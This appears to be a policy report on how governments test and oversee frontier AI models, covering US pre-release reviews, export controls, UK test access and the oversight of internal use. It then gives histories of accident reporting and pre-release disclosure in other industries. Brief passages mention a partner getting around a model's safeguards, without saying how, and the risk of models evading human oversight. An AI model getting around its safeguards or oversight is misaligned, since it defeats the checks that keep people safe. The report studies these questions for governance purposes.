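*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August. CBS News reported in September that the White House had still not published it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it.

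### Why the government suspended Claude Fable 5

Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the US government showed that it didn't need a licensing scheme to stop a model. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5, a public version, with extra safeguards, of its more powerful Mythos 5. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, citing national security.

The government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied with the government's export control order. The order required any foreign person to have an export licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States, according to an analysis by the Center for Strategic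 and International Studies cited in News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees lost access, and the models went offline for users worldwide.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Neither side explained what had changed technically. Mythos 5 became available again only to a vetted group of American organisations.

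The order was not pre-market approval, the fourth step, although Lutnick used the word "approve" and Anthropic needed permission for a few weeks to supply the two models to foreigners. Fable 5 was already on sale, and the order did not require other developers to seek a licence before launching their own models.

The suspension shows that the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 gives developers little protection. The disclaimer limits what officials can do under one section of the order, and the Commerce Department used a different power. Later in June, OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered the model first to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers".

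OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that developers probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Calling their compliance "voluntary" is legally accurate but understates the pressure on the companies.

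### A bill that would require review

The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 10 November 2026, would replace that informal pressure with a legal duty. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again after substantial modifications, and hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

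The NSA would examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations, so the bill would reach the fourth step. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

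This exception protects developers from an agency that never answers. It could also let a dangerous model through because the agency had too few staff, which is a real possibility if several companies submit models in the same month. The bill had gone to committee by late November and was far from becoming law.

### The dispute over UK access

The UK has had to rely on goodwill to test American models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI to test. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that American bodies had tested the model, and that this was the first time Anthropic had left the British institute out of its pre-release testing. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days later.

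Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The models included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint, a senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing them with partners.

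That is a sensible reason for going first, if the delay is short. A model that can find unknown flaws in government software is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each extra organisation with access is another place it could leak from. But the UK also has systems to secure, and waiting leaves it less time to do so.

The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Astra fits that policy only if American testers finished before the British ones started, which is possible but unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. Mint presents the decision as compliance with the White House, whereas Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

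On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reports that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped secure the agreement.

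Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. His caution is justified, because UK AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind and had tested Anthropic's models for two years, but this gave it no right to see Mythos 5.1.

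Voluntary test access depends on the developer's consent and, for American models, on the White House allowing it. A British law could help secure the developer's consent by making test access a condition of selling a model in the UK. But the US could still use export controls to stop a developer from sharing its model, and the developer might then have to keep the model off the British market.

### Models already in use inside the company

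One objection to all these schemes is that disclosure at release comes too late. Developers often use a model internally to write software or run research before they sell it, and it can cause harm during that time. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so even a perfect system card at launch would not have helped Hugging Face.

Some rules apply before release. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers must also explain in their published frameworks how they manage these risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The EU Code calls for lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life, including during development.

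California requires summaries every three months, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing. Even on the standard schedule, staff could use a new model for most of a quarter before the state heard about its risks. The office receives a summary of the company's own assessment but no access to the model, and the law keeps the summary from the public.

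Developers have begun to offer outsiders earlier access to their models. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms. Anthropic has gone further by giving six researchers from METR the kind of access its own employees have.

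Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagree about how much this will achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes it as the sort of oversight people have been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs would rather have it than not, but he says six people cannot audit a frontier developer. They would have to read internal risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results while designing their own tests. He points out that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

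Krell is probably right about the workload, but six people inside the company can still notice things that nobody outside could. The more serious weakness is that Anthropic invited them and could presumably end the arrangement.

A model changes during training, so an early test result from March may be wrong by May. This is a reason to repeat the tests rather than wait for release. A legal duty could start when employees begin using a model widely. SB 53 already treats extensive internal use as a decision that calls for a risk review, though only by the developer.

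### Can a secret test inform the public?

Critics also object that the federal framework is secret. They argue, according to Semafor, that governments do not approve medicines or check car safety by secret methods, and that a hidden process gives people little reason to trust the result. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, another campaign group, sued for records and obtained 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, says the framework has been only "very partly" revealed.

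Semafor replies that there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. On this view, the review is meant to help the government learn about new hacking abilities early, for defence and for its own operations, and a government would naturally keep that private. This fairly explains why officials want the tests, but it also supports the critics' main point, since a test with this purpose can't reassure the public that a model is safe.

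The framework can keep its test questions secret and still make other parts public. De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but she distinguishes a process with published thresholds and deadlines from one that rests on officials' discretion. She points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades, the government published the technical limits that brought a product under those rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing a rough measure of computing power or capability so that developers know when to expect a review.

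The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on who checks the NSA, whose director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which have security clearances and do not depend on AI developers for money, assess the standards independently. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because companies currently cannot tell whether they qualify.

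Independent review would make errors easier to catch, but the public would still have to take the conclusions on trust. A government body can do more, as UK AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release and published an evaluation. In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched a testing programme at Binghamton University, to which more than 80 scientists will contribute. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, they can study only what companies disclose publicly, so they will miss unreleased models.

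The federal government could publish the name of each model it reviews, the dates of the review and whether the developer acted on the findings. This wouldn't help an attacker much, and it would at least show which companies had declined to take part. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend this. President Trump set up the group on 4 October and gave it 120 days to propose how to oversee AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), so its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027.

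## How earlier technologies came to report accidents

Britain began collecting accident reports from railway companies in 1840. The United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, but the rule needed to put it into effect was still not in place in November 2026. Reporting duties were also introduced for aviation, nuclear power, medicines and automated vehicles, often after a disaster but seldom because of that disaster alone.

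| Technology | First commercial use | First widely noticed disaster | First compulsory duty | First regular government publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways (Britain) | 1825; first intercity steam line 1830 | 1830 | 1840 on request, 1842 automatically | Early 1840s |
| Aviation (US) | 1914 (first flight 1903) | 1908 | 1926, on the government, to publish causes | Late 1920s |
| Nuclear power (US) | 1957 | 1979 | Before 1979 in plant licences; general rules in 1980 and 1984 | 1975 |
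| Medicines (Britain) | Long before any regulator | 1961 | 1971, in companies' licences | 1960s |
| Computer security (US) | 1951 | 1988 | 2003 in California; 2009 federally for health records; general federal law of 2022 not yet in effect | 1988 for software flaws, 2010 for breaches of health records |
| Automated vehicles (US) | 2018 | 2018 | 2014 in California, 2021 federally | 2015 in California, 2022 federally |

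### Railways

ORR's *175 years making Britain's railways safer*, a history by the rail regulator, dates the first passenger line, which was horse-drawn, to 1807 and the first with locomotives to 1825. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened on 15 September 1830, was the first to link two large cities by steam. On its opening day a locomotive ran over William Huskisson, a Member of Parliament, who died that evening.

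Prosser (2014), in *Making our railways safer*, quotes a peer who said this death led to the creation of the Railway Inspectorate. The death may have contributed, but Parliament took ten years to act, and by then the network had grown and accidents had become frequent.

The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* became law on 10 August. It let the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, order railway companies to report all accidents that had injured anyone. A company had 30 days to reply and could owe £20 for each further day of wilful neglect. The board could also appoint inspectors, who could enter any railway and examine its engines and buildings. Nobody could become an inspector within a year of serving as a railway director.

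The text of the Act required companies to report accidents only when the board asked. A paper from the LMS Society, a railway heritage group, however, describes the Act as requiring companies to notify the board of any accident.

Two years later, the UK Parliament closed that gap with the *Railway Regulation Act 1842*, which gave companies 48 hours to notify the board of any accident that seriously injured a member of the public. A company that wilfully failed to do so faced a penalty of £5 a day. The board could also require companies to submit returns of serious accidents that hurt nobody. These returns were privileged, and no court could accept them as evidence, but the Act did not protect the 48-hour notices in this way. The protection for returns was close to the narrow kind of safe harbour now under discussion for AI developers.

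The board's figures soon reached the public. The return for 1841, which The Peel Web reproduces, lists 24 deaths in 29 accidents that endangered the public through no fault of the passengers. There had been 22 deaths in 28 such accidents in the last five months of 1840 alone, and a contemporary commentary on The Victorian Web welcomed the "marked diminution". The numbers are too small to prove that reporting had made railways safer, since a few bad crashes could have reversed the trend.

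The figures also left out many workers because the board had not asked companies about accidents that posed no danger to the public. Even the incomplete return includes 28 deaths among railway staff, more than the 24 in the category that had improved.

The UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* required railway companies to notify the Board of Trade of any accident that killed or injured anyone, including staff. They also had to report every derailment of a passenger train and every collision involving one, even if nobody was hurt. Companies had to send notices by the earliest practicable post, or by telegraph if the board ordered it. Inspectors could summon railway staff and demand documents, and the board had to publish every report of an accident inquiry.

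But the inspectors could not make companies follow their advice. For years they had recommended automatic brakes that worked along the whole train, and signalling that kept trains a safe distance apart. Publication had helped to establish what needed fixing, but many companies had put off the expense. Parliament did not give the board power to require both measures until 1889, weeks after runaway carriages at Armagh in Ireland killed about 80 people.

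Britain gave rail accident investigation to a separate body much later, creating the Rail Accident Investigation Branch in 2005, six years after the Ladbroke Grove crash in London killed 31 people. Turner, an engineer at the regulator, visited the crash site as an inspector. His blog post about the experience describes the resulting division of work between standards-setting, investigation and regulation.

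In the United States, public demands for action on railway safety were mounting by 1870, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993). It attributes the conflicting casualty figures of the following decades largely to the lack of standard reports before the Accident Reports Act of 1910. Federal reporting began before that act, as the US Congress (1901) had already ordered interstate railroads to submit monthly accident reports under oath.

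Regular publication also came before the 1910 law. The Interstate Commerce Commission's *Collisions and derailments of trains and casualties to persons on railroads* (1910), one of a series of bulletins, covers January to March of that year, and the US Congress (1910) passed the Act in May. According to the federal Monthly Catalog, the Act also authorised the commission to investigate accidents, so it no longer had to rely on a company's own account.

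US law (*49 USC 20901*) still requires railroads to report accidents monthly under oath. If a railroad blames an accident on human error, the employee concerned may now add a statement to the report. Federal law also bars people from using these reports in lawsuits for damages.

### Aviation

The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903. The first widely noticed disaster came in 1908, when Thomas Selfridge, an army officer, died in a crash while flying as Orville Wright's passenger. The first scheduled passenger airline started in Florida in 1914.

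Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 after aircraft makers and airlines asked for federal rules, because they thought the public would not trust flying without them. No single crash forced Congress to act. The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to investigate, record and make public the causes of civil air accidents, so the duty to disclose fell on the government.

At first the department published mainly statistics and kept its findings on individual crashes private, partly for fear of lawsuits. This secrecy became hard to defend after a crash in 1931 killed Knute Rockne, a famous American football coach, and seven others. In 1934 Congress gave the department power to summon witnesses and required it to publish the causes of fatal accidents. The same law kept the department's reports out of court, which removed much of the reason for secrecy.

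The department also ran the airways, so it might have to blame itself for a crash. Congress created an independent Air Safety Board in 1938, but President Roosevelt abolished it two years later. Its eventual successor, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), opened inside the Department of Transportation in April 1967 and became fully independent only in 1975. Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight.

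The NTSB publishes its findings but cannot fine an airline or change a rule. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* argues that companies are more willing to work with the board because it lacks these powers, and that they also take part to get information about the accident.

The board's public records have become a model for AI researchers. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the AI Incident Database, shows how users can search the NTSB's records by criteria such as weather, aircraft, operator and phase of flight. But *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI databases lack the specialist teams that investigate aviation cases.

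### Aviation's near-miss system

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 so that such warnings would reach more people. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the work to the space agency, NASA, whose Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in April 1976.

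The system works in four steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of an unsafe event. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter to ask for details.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing, and removes identifying details from its own records.
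4. NASA warns the FAA or others about urgent hazards and adds anonymised reports to a public database.

Reporters have two kinds of protection. An FAA regulation prevents the agency from using the reports in enforcement action. Under a separate policy, if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not fine the reporter or suspend the reporter's licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
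- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The system protects people who quickly report their honest mistakes, but the FAA may still record the violation and can prove it with radar data or other witnesses. NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. It removes names from other reports, which makes them harder to trace, but the waiver does not bind an employer or someone suing for damages.

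According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, the system has received more than two million reports and has produced information that no other source had. The total is a poor measure of danger because many pilots file a report to protect themselves whenever they might have broken a rule. But the same incentive brings in accounts of events that pilots would otherwise not have reported.

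American railways tried to copy the aviation system and also had NASA run it. Only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. The two systems offered much the same protections, but the FAA had involved pilots, airlines and others in designing its system from an early stage and had won their support.

### Nuclear power

The first civil nuclear plants were a small Soviet reactor at Obninsk, which began supplying electricity in 1954, Calder Hall in Britain, which opened in 1956, and Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. A fire at Windscale in England drew wide attention in October 1957, but that reactor made plutonium for weapons. The first widely noticed disaster at an American civil plant came on 28 March 1979, when part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though little radiation escaped.

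American nuclear plants already had to report unusual events under their licences, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been publishing regular reports on serious ones since 1975. One such licence report covered an event in September 1977, when a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. They realised their mistake in about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so it was not damaged. The operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake 18 months later, at a plant from the same manufacturer, because nobody had passed on the lesson.

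The nuclear industry responded within nine months by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and circulates lessons from events. The institute keeps its evaluations confidential, which lets managers be frank with inspectors who know the work, but people living near a plant can't read the results.

The NRC tightened its own rules over a longer period. In 1980 it required plants to report significant events promptly by telephone. From January 1984 a second rule standardised the written reports, which had to cover an event's causes and the steps to prevent another. Plants had 30 days to write them, which the NRC later extended to 60. The NRC publishes these reports, and many describe equipment failures that harmed nobody.

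After the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not promptly warn other countries. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and the Soviet government announced the accident only that evening. Countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it came into force a month later.

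The treaty requires a government to notify other countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But it applies only when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. The government that had the accident is the first to judge whether these conditions are met, and the treaty sets no penalty for getting it wrong.

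The IAEA also collects reports of less dramatic events through separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. It generally expects a country to have a national reporting system before joining the power plant system. National officials can then filter out trivial reports and send on those with lessons for other countries.

### Medicines

Companies sold medicines for centuries before governments collected reports about them. Thalidomide went on sale as a sedative in West Germany in 1957 and in Britain in 1958, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. The drug caused severe limb defects and other damage in about 10,000 babies worldwide. The manufacturers withdrew it in both countries in late 1961, after doctors had begun to link the defects to the drug.

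No single doctor saw many affected babies, so the pattern took years to emerge. In 1964, Britain's new Committee on Safety of Drugs started the Yellow Card scheme, in which doctors and dentists sent in a card about any suspected adverse reaction, without having to prove that a drug had caused it. Ministers promised never to use the cards to discipline doctors or to question the cost of their prescriptions.

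Reporting was voluntary for doctors and largely still is. The Medicines Act 1968, which took effect in 1971, introduced compulsory licences for new medicines and required the companies holding them to keep records of adverse reactions and supply them to the authorities. American companies had been under a similar duty since 1962. Britain has since opened the Yellow Card scheme to pharmacists, nurses and patients, and the authorities publish summaries of the reactions reported for each drug.

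The scheme had an early success with the contraceptive pill. Reports of blood clots suggested that pills with more oestrogen were riskier, and in December 1969 the committee advised doctors to prescribe lower doses. The scheme did much worse with practolol, a heart drug that went on sale in 1970 and damaged some patients' eyes. Doctors reported few cases until medical journals described the problem in 1974 and 1975, and then reported many older ones. A voluntary scheme works best when doctors already suspect the drug, and they may not suspect it when the harm is unfamiliar.

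### Computer security

Companies began selling electronic computers in 1951. The first computer security disaster to attract wide attention came on 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. By a rough estimate, it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those on the internet at the time.

Many administrators had disconnected their machines from the network, which made it hard for them to share information. Within weeks, the US defence department's research agency funded a response centre, later known as the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre took reports, helped victims and published warnings about software flaws, but it could not make anyone report an attack.

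Compulsory reporting developed piecemeal. A California law that took effect in 2003 required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Federal rules for health records followed in 2009, and the health department has published a list of large breaches since 2010. By 2023, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicated each other.

Congress passed a more general law in March 2022, after a 2021 attack shut down a major fuel pipeline. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) gives companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. New York later adopted the same 72-hour deadline, and nearly the same standard of belief, for AI developers.

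CIRCIA's deadlines do not bind anyone until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, then missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). After missing another target in September 2026, it sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule was still there on 11 November. The review can take up to 90 days, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), so it could last until late December. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

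One reason for the delay is the number of companies involved. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). Companies objected that the proposal would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, duplicate other federal rules and collect sensitive information from victims (Mondaq, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Some of these objections are reasonable, but the companies making them would also bear the cost of reporting. A law on frontier AI covers far fewer companies, so it should be easier to implement.

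Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting changes what companies do. One study of state laws on data breaches found that requiring companies to report to the state attorney general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having anything to report. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole.

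### Automated vehicles

California began regulating tests of self-driving cars in September 2014, before anyone had sold rides in them or died in an accident involving one. Companies had to report every collision within 10 days. The state at first kept the reports confidential, then began releasing them in 2015 after the Associated Press pushed for their release.

The first widely noticed disaster happened in Arizona, which had no such rule. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The board also blamed Uber's weak safety management, which a simple crash report might not have revealed. Waymo launched the first commercial robotaxi service that December, also in Arizona.

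The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, did not order companies to report crashes until June 2021. By then, crashes of ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems had also become a concern, and the order covered these cars as well as self-driving vehicles. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day of learning of them, and a later amendment extended the deadline to five days.

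NHTSA published its first data in June 2022. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance, but this did not show that its system was the most dangerous. Tesla had many more cars with driver assistance on the road than most of its rivals, and its cars automatically sent the company crash data, while other carmakers often had to wait for a customer to complain. NHTSA warned that it had no data on how far each company's cars had driven.

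The order also gave NHTSA a way to punish incomplete reports. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and later agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. The omission mattered because the car had dragged her while trying to pull over, a fault that Cruise had to correct across its fleet.

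### A study of nine industries

For *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, later published in the proceedings of a 2026 AI conference, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim looked for lessons in other industries. They compiled a list of 22 safety-critical industries from 11 articles, then kept those with well-documented public information, at least two kinds of reporter, and reporting systems that were not mainly for handling emergencies. The nine that remained were nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

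They then classified reporting systems in each industry by seven features: the purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. The study covers nine industries, some of which have many reporting systems. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes.

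A single reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people are less candid when they fear punishment. Industries therefore often run separate systems. Compulsory reports mostly concern serious harm and generally go to regulators, while voluntary systems tend to collect near misses.

Near misses are also far more common than serious harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several groups, since each sees different events. In one American study, airlines, airports and others reported an estimated 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff added details that were missing elsewhere.

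Vague rules make evasion easier. When NHTSA did not clearly specify which documents carmakers had to hand over about defects, some gave misleading answers or denied that a defect affected safety. One carmaker later recalled cars for the faults it had disputed. Legal protection might make people more open. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would report more if courts could not obtain their reports. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do, but the success of the aviation system also suggests that legal protection helps.

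The study can't show that reporting makes an industry safer. It covers industries with established reporting systems, so it provides little evidence about those where reporting never took hold, and it does not weigh costs against benefits. Most of its cases are American, and it leaves out the automotive industry, although crash reports from automated vehicles are among the closest precedents for reports on AI agents. Wei and Heim themselves doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, because AI companies compete fiercely, have few labour unions and cause harm in many different industries.

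### Patterns and exceptions

Disasters usually came before the duty to report them. Huskisson died ten years before the first railway accident returns, and the Morris worm came long before any general law requiring reports of cyberattacks. California's rule for self-driving cars was an exception, since it came more than three years before the death in Tempe. But the rule applied only in California, so a company that disliked it could test its cars in Arizona.

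Voluntary arrangements tend to come sooner than binding ones. The computer security response centre took weeks to set up and the nuclear industry's institute took nine months, partly because neither needed a new law. But governments adopted a binding treaty on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. They could move quickly because the treaty imposed a narrow duty and no penalties, and because the Soviet Union had reason to repair its reputation.

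Governments often make companies report serious harm and leave near misses to voluntary schemes, as in American aviation. But from 1871, British railway companies had to report derailments of passenger trains even if nobody was hurt, and American nuclear plants must also report some near misses. In both cases, the rules list recognisable events, such as derailments, so a company doesn't have to judge how close it came to disaster.

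Many schemes offer some protection to people who report accidents. Courts could not use the 1842 railway returns as evidence, British doctors were promised that they would not be disciplined, and American pilots can avoid a suspension. The federal order on automated vehicles offers no comparable protection, but companies file reports under it because NHTSA can fine them. Cruise's omission shows the weakness of relying on penalties. The regulator caught it partly because a video existed, and a regulator would find it harder to catch an AI developer that held the only logs.

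Investigators usually gained independence from regulators late. In Britain, railway investigators became independent 165 years after the first inspectors, and in American aviation it took almost half a century from the 1926 Act. The NTSB was already independent when an automated vehicle crashed in Tempe, so it could investigate at once. An existing investigator can take on a new technology if it is similar enough to one the investigator already covers.

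Reports often failed to prevent the next accident because nobody had to act on them. Railway companies ignored inspectors' advice about brakes until the Armagh crash, and the operators at Three Mile Island never received the warning from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Reporting worked better for the contraceptive pill because the committee that collected reports of blood clots could also write to every doctor in Britain, and doctors could change a prescription the same day.

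## How earlier technologies came to disclose before release

Before 1938, American companies could sell most new medicines without telling the government anything about them. Since 1962, they have needed government approval. Genetically modified foods went on sale in the United States in 1994, and their developers can still choose whether to consult the food safety regulator.

The table starts with the weakest duty.

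| Case | Waiting period | What the authority could do | If the authority did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified foods, US, since 1992 | None | Ask questions; act against unsafe food on sale | Sale could begin |
| Recombinant DNA, US, from 1976 | None fixed | Withhold research funding | Funded work had to wait |
| Railways, Britain, from 1840 | One month | Inspect | The line could open |
| Railways, Britain, from 1842 | One month | Postpone opening, a month at a time | The line could open |
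| New chemicals, US, 1979 to 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Restrict or ban production | Production could begin |
| Medicines, US, 1938 to 1962 | 60 days, extendable to 180 | Refuse | Sale could begin |
| New chemicals, US, since 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Restrict or ban production | Production has to wait |
| Medicines, US, since 1962 | 180 days in the statute | Refuse | Sale has to wait |
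| Aircraft, US, since 1927 | None fixed | Refuse a certificate | Commercial use has to wait |

The last column separates notice from approval. Under a notice rule, the authority has to act to stop a product, so a staff shortage at the authority helps the company. Under an approval rule, the same shortage keeps the product off the market.

### Modified foods

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food and medicines, issued its *Statement of Policy* on genetically modified crops in May 1992, two years before the first one went on sale. The policy relied mainly on the agency's power to act against unsafe food after it reached the market. A substance that genetic modification added to a food needed approval before sale only if experts did not generally recognise it as safe. The FDA expected most added substances to resemble the proteins, fats and carbohydrates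 that people already ate. Biotechnology companies had asked for "strong but appropriate oversight" to secure public confidence.

Calgene, which had developed a tomato called the Flavr Savr, was the first company to consult the FDA. It had also given the plant a gene for resistance to two antibiotics, to identify cells that had taken up the new DNA. The protein this gene produced raised questions the FDA had never considered for a food, so Calgene applied to have the protein approved as a food additive. The FDA approved it in May 1994.

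Later consultations were usually simpler. A developer met FDA officials to identify possible problems, gathered data and submitted a summary. If the officials were satisfied, they replied that they had no further questions. The developer's own tests could reveal dangers. One company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make better animal feed, then found that people allergic to Brazil nuts also reacted to the beans, and never sold them.

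In January 2001, the FDA proposed a rule that would have required developers to submit their data at least 120 days before selling a modified food. The agency could have extended its evaluation by another 120 days. It had already completed more than 45 consultations, and believed that every developer with a modified food on the American market had consulted it. It knew of no new evidence that these foods were unsafe. But it had received more than 35,000 comments, and some members of the public doubted that companies would keep consulting it voluntarily.

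Even under this rule, developers would not have needed FDA approval. If a developer's evidence was inadequate, the FDA would have written that it "expects" the company not to market the food. If the company marketed it anyway, the agency could have used its ordinary powers, such as seizing the food or seeking a court order. The FDA would also normally have disclosed each notice when it arrived instead of waiting until the end of the review.

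In a statement published by Just Food, the president of the industry's main trade body welcomed the proposal as a milestone towards maintaining consumer confidence. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in its comments to the FDA that brand reputation and legal liability already gave companies reason to sell safe food. It also objected that the rule singled out foods for how they were bred rather than for their risks. The FDA answered that genetic engineering let breeders introduce genes from almost any organism, which made surprises more likely.

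The FDA never adopted the rule. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported in 2008 that the agency considered voluntary notice sufficient, and an FDA web page archived in 2012 still listed the rule as a proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House of Representatives passed a bill in 2015 with a new notification system for modified food plants, but the bill did not become law.

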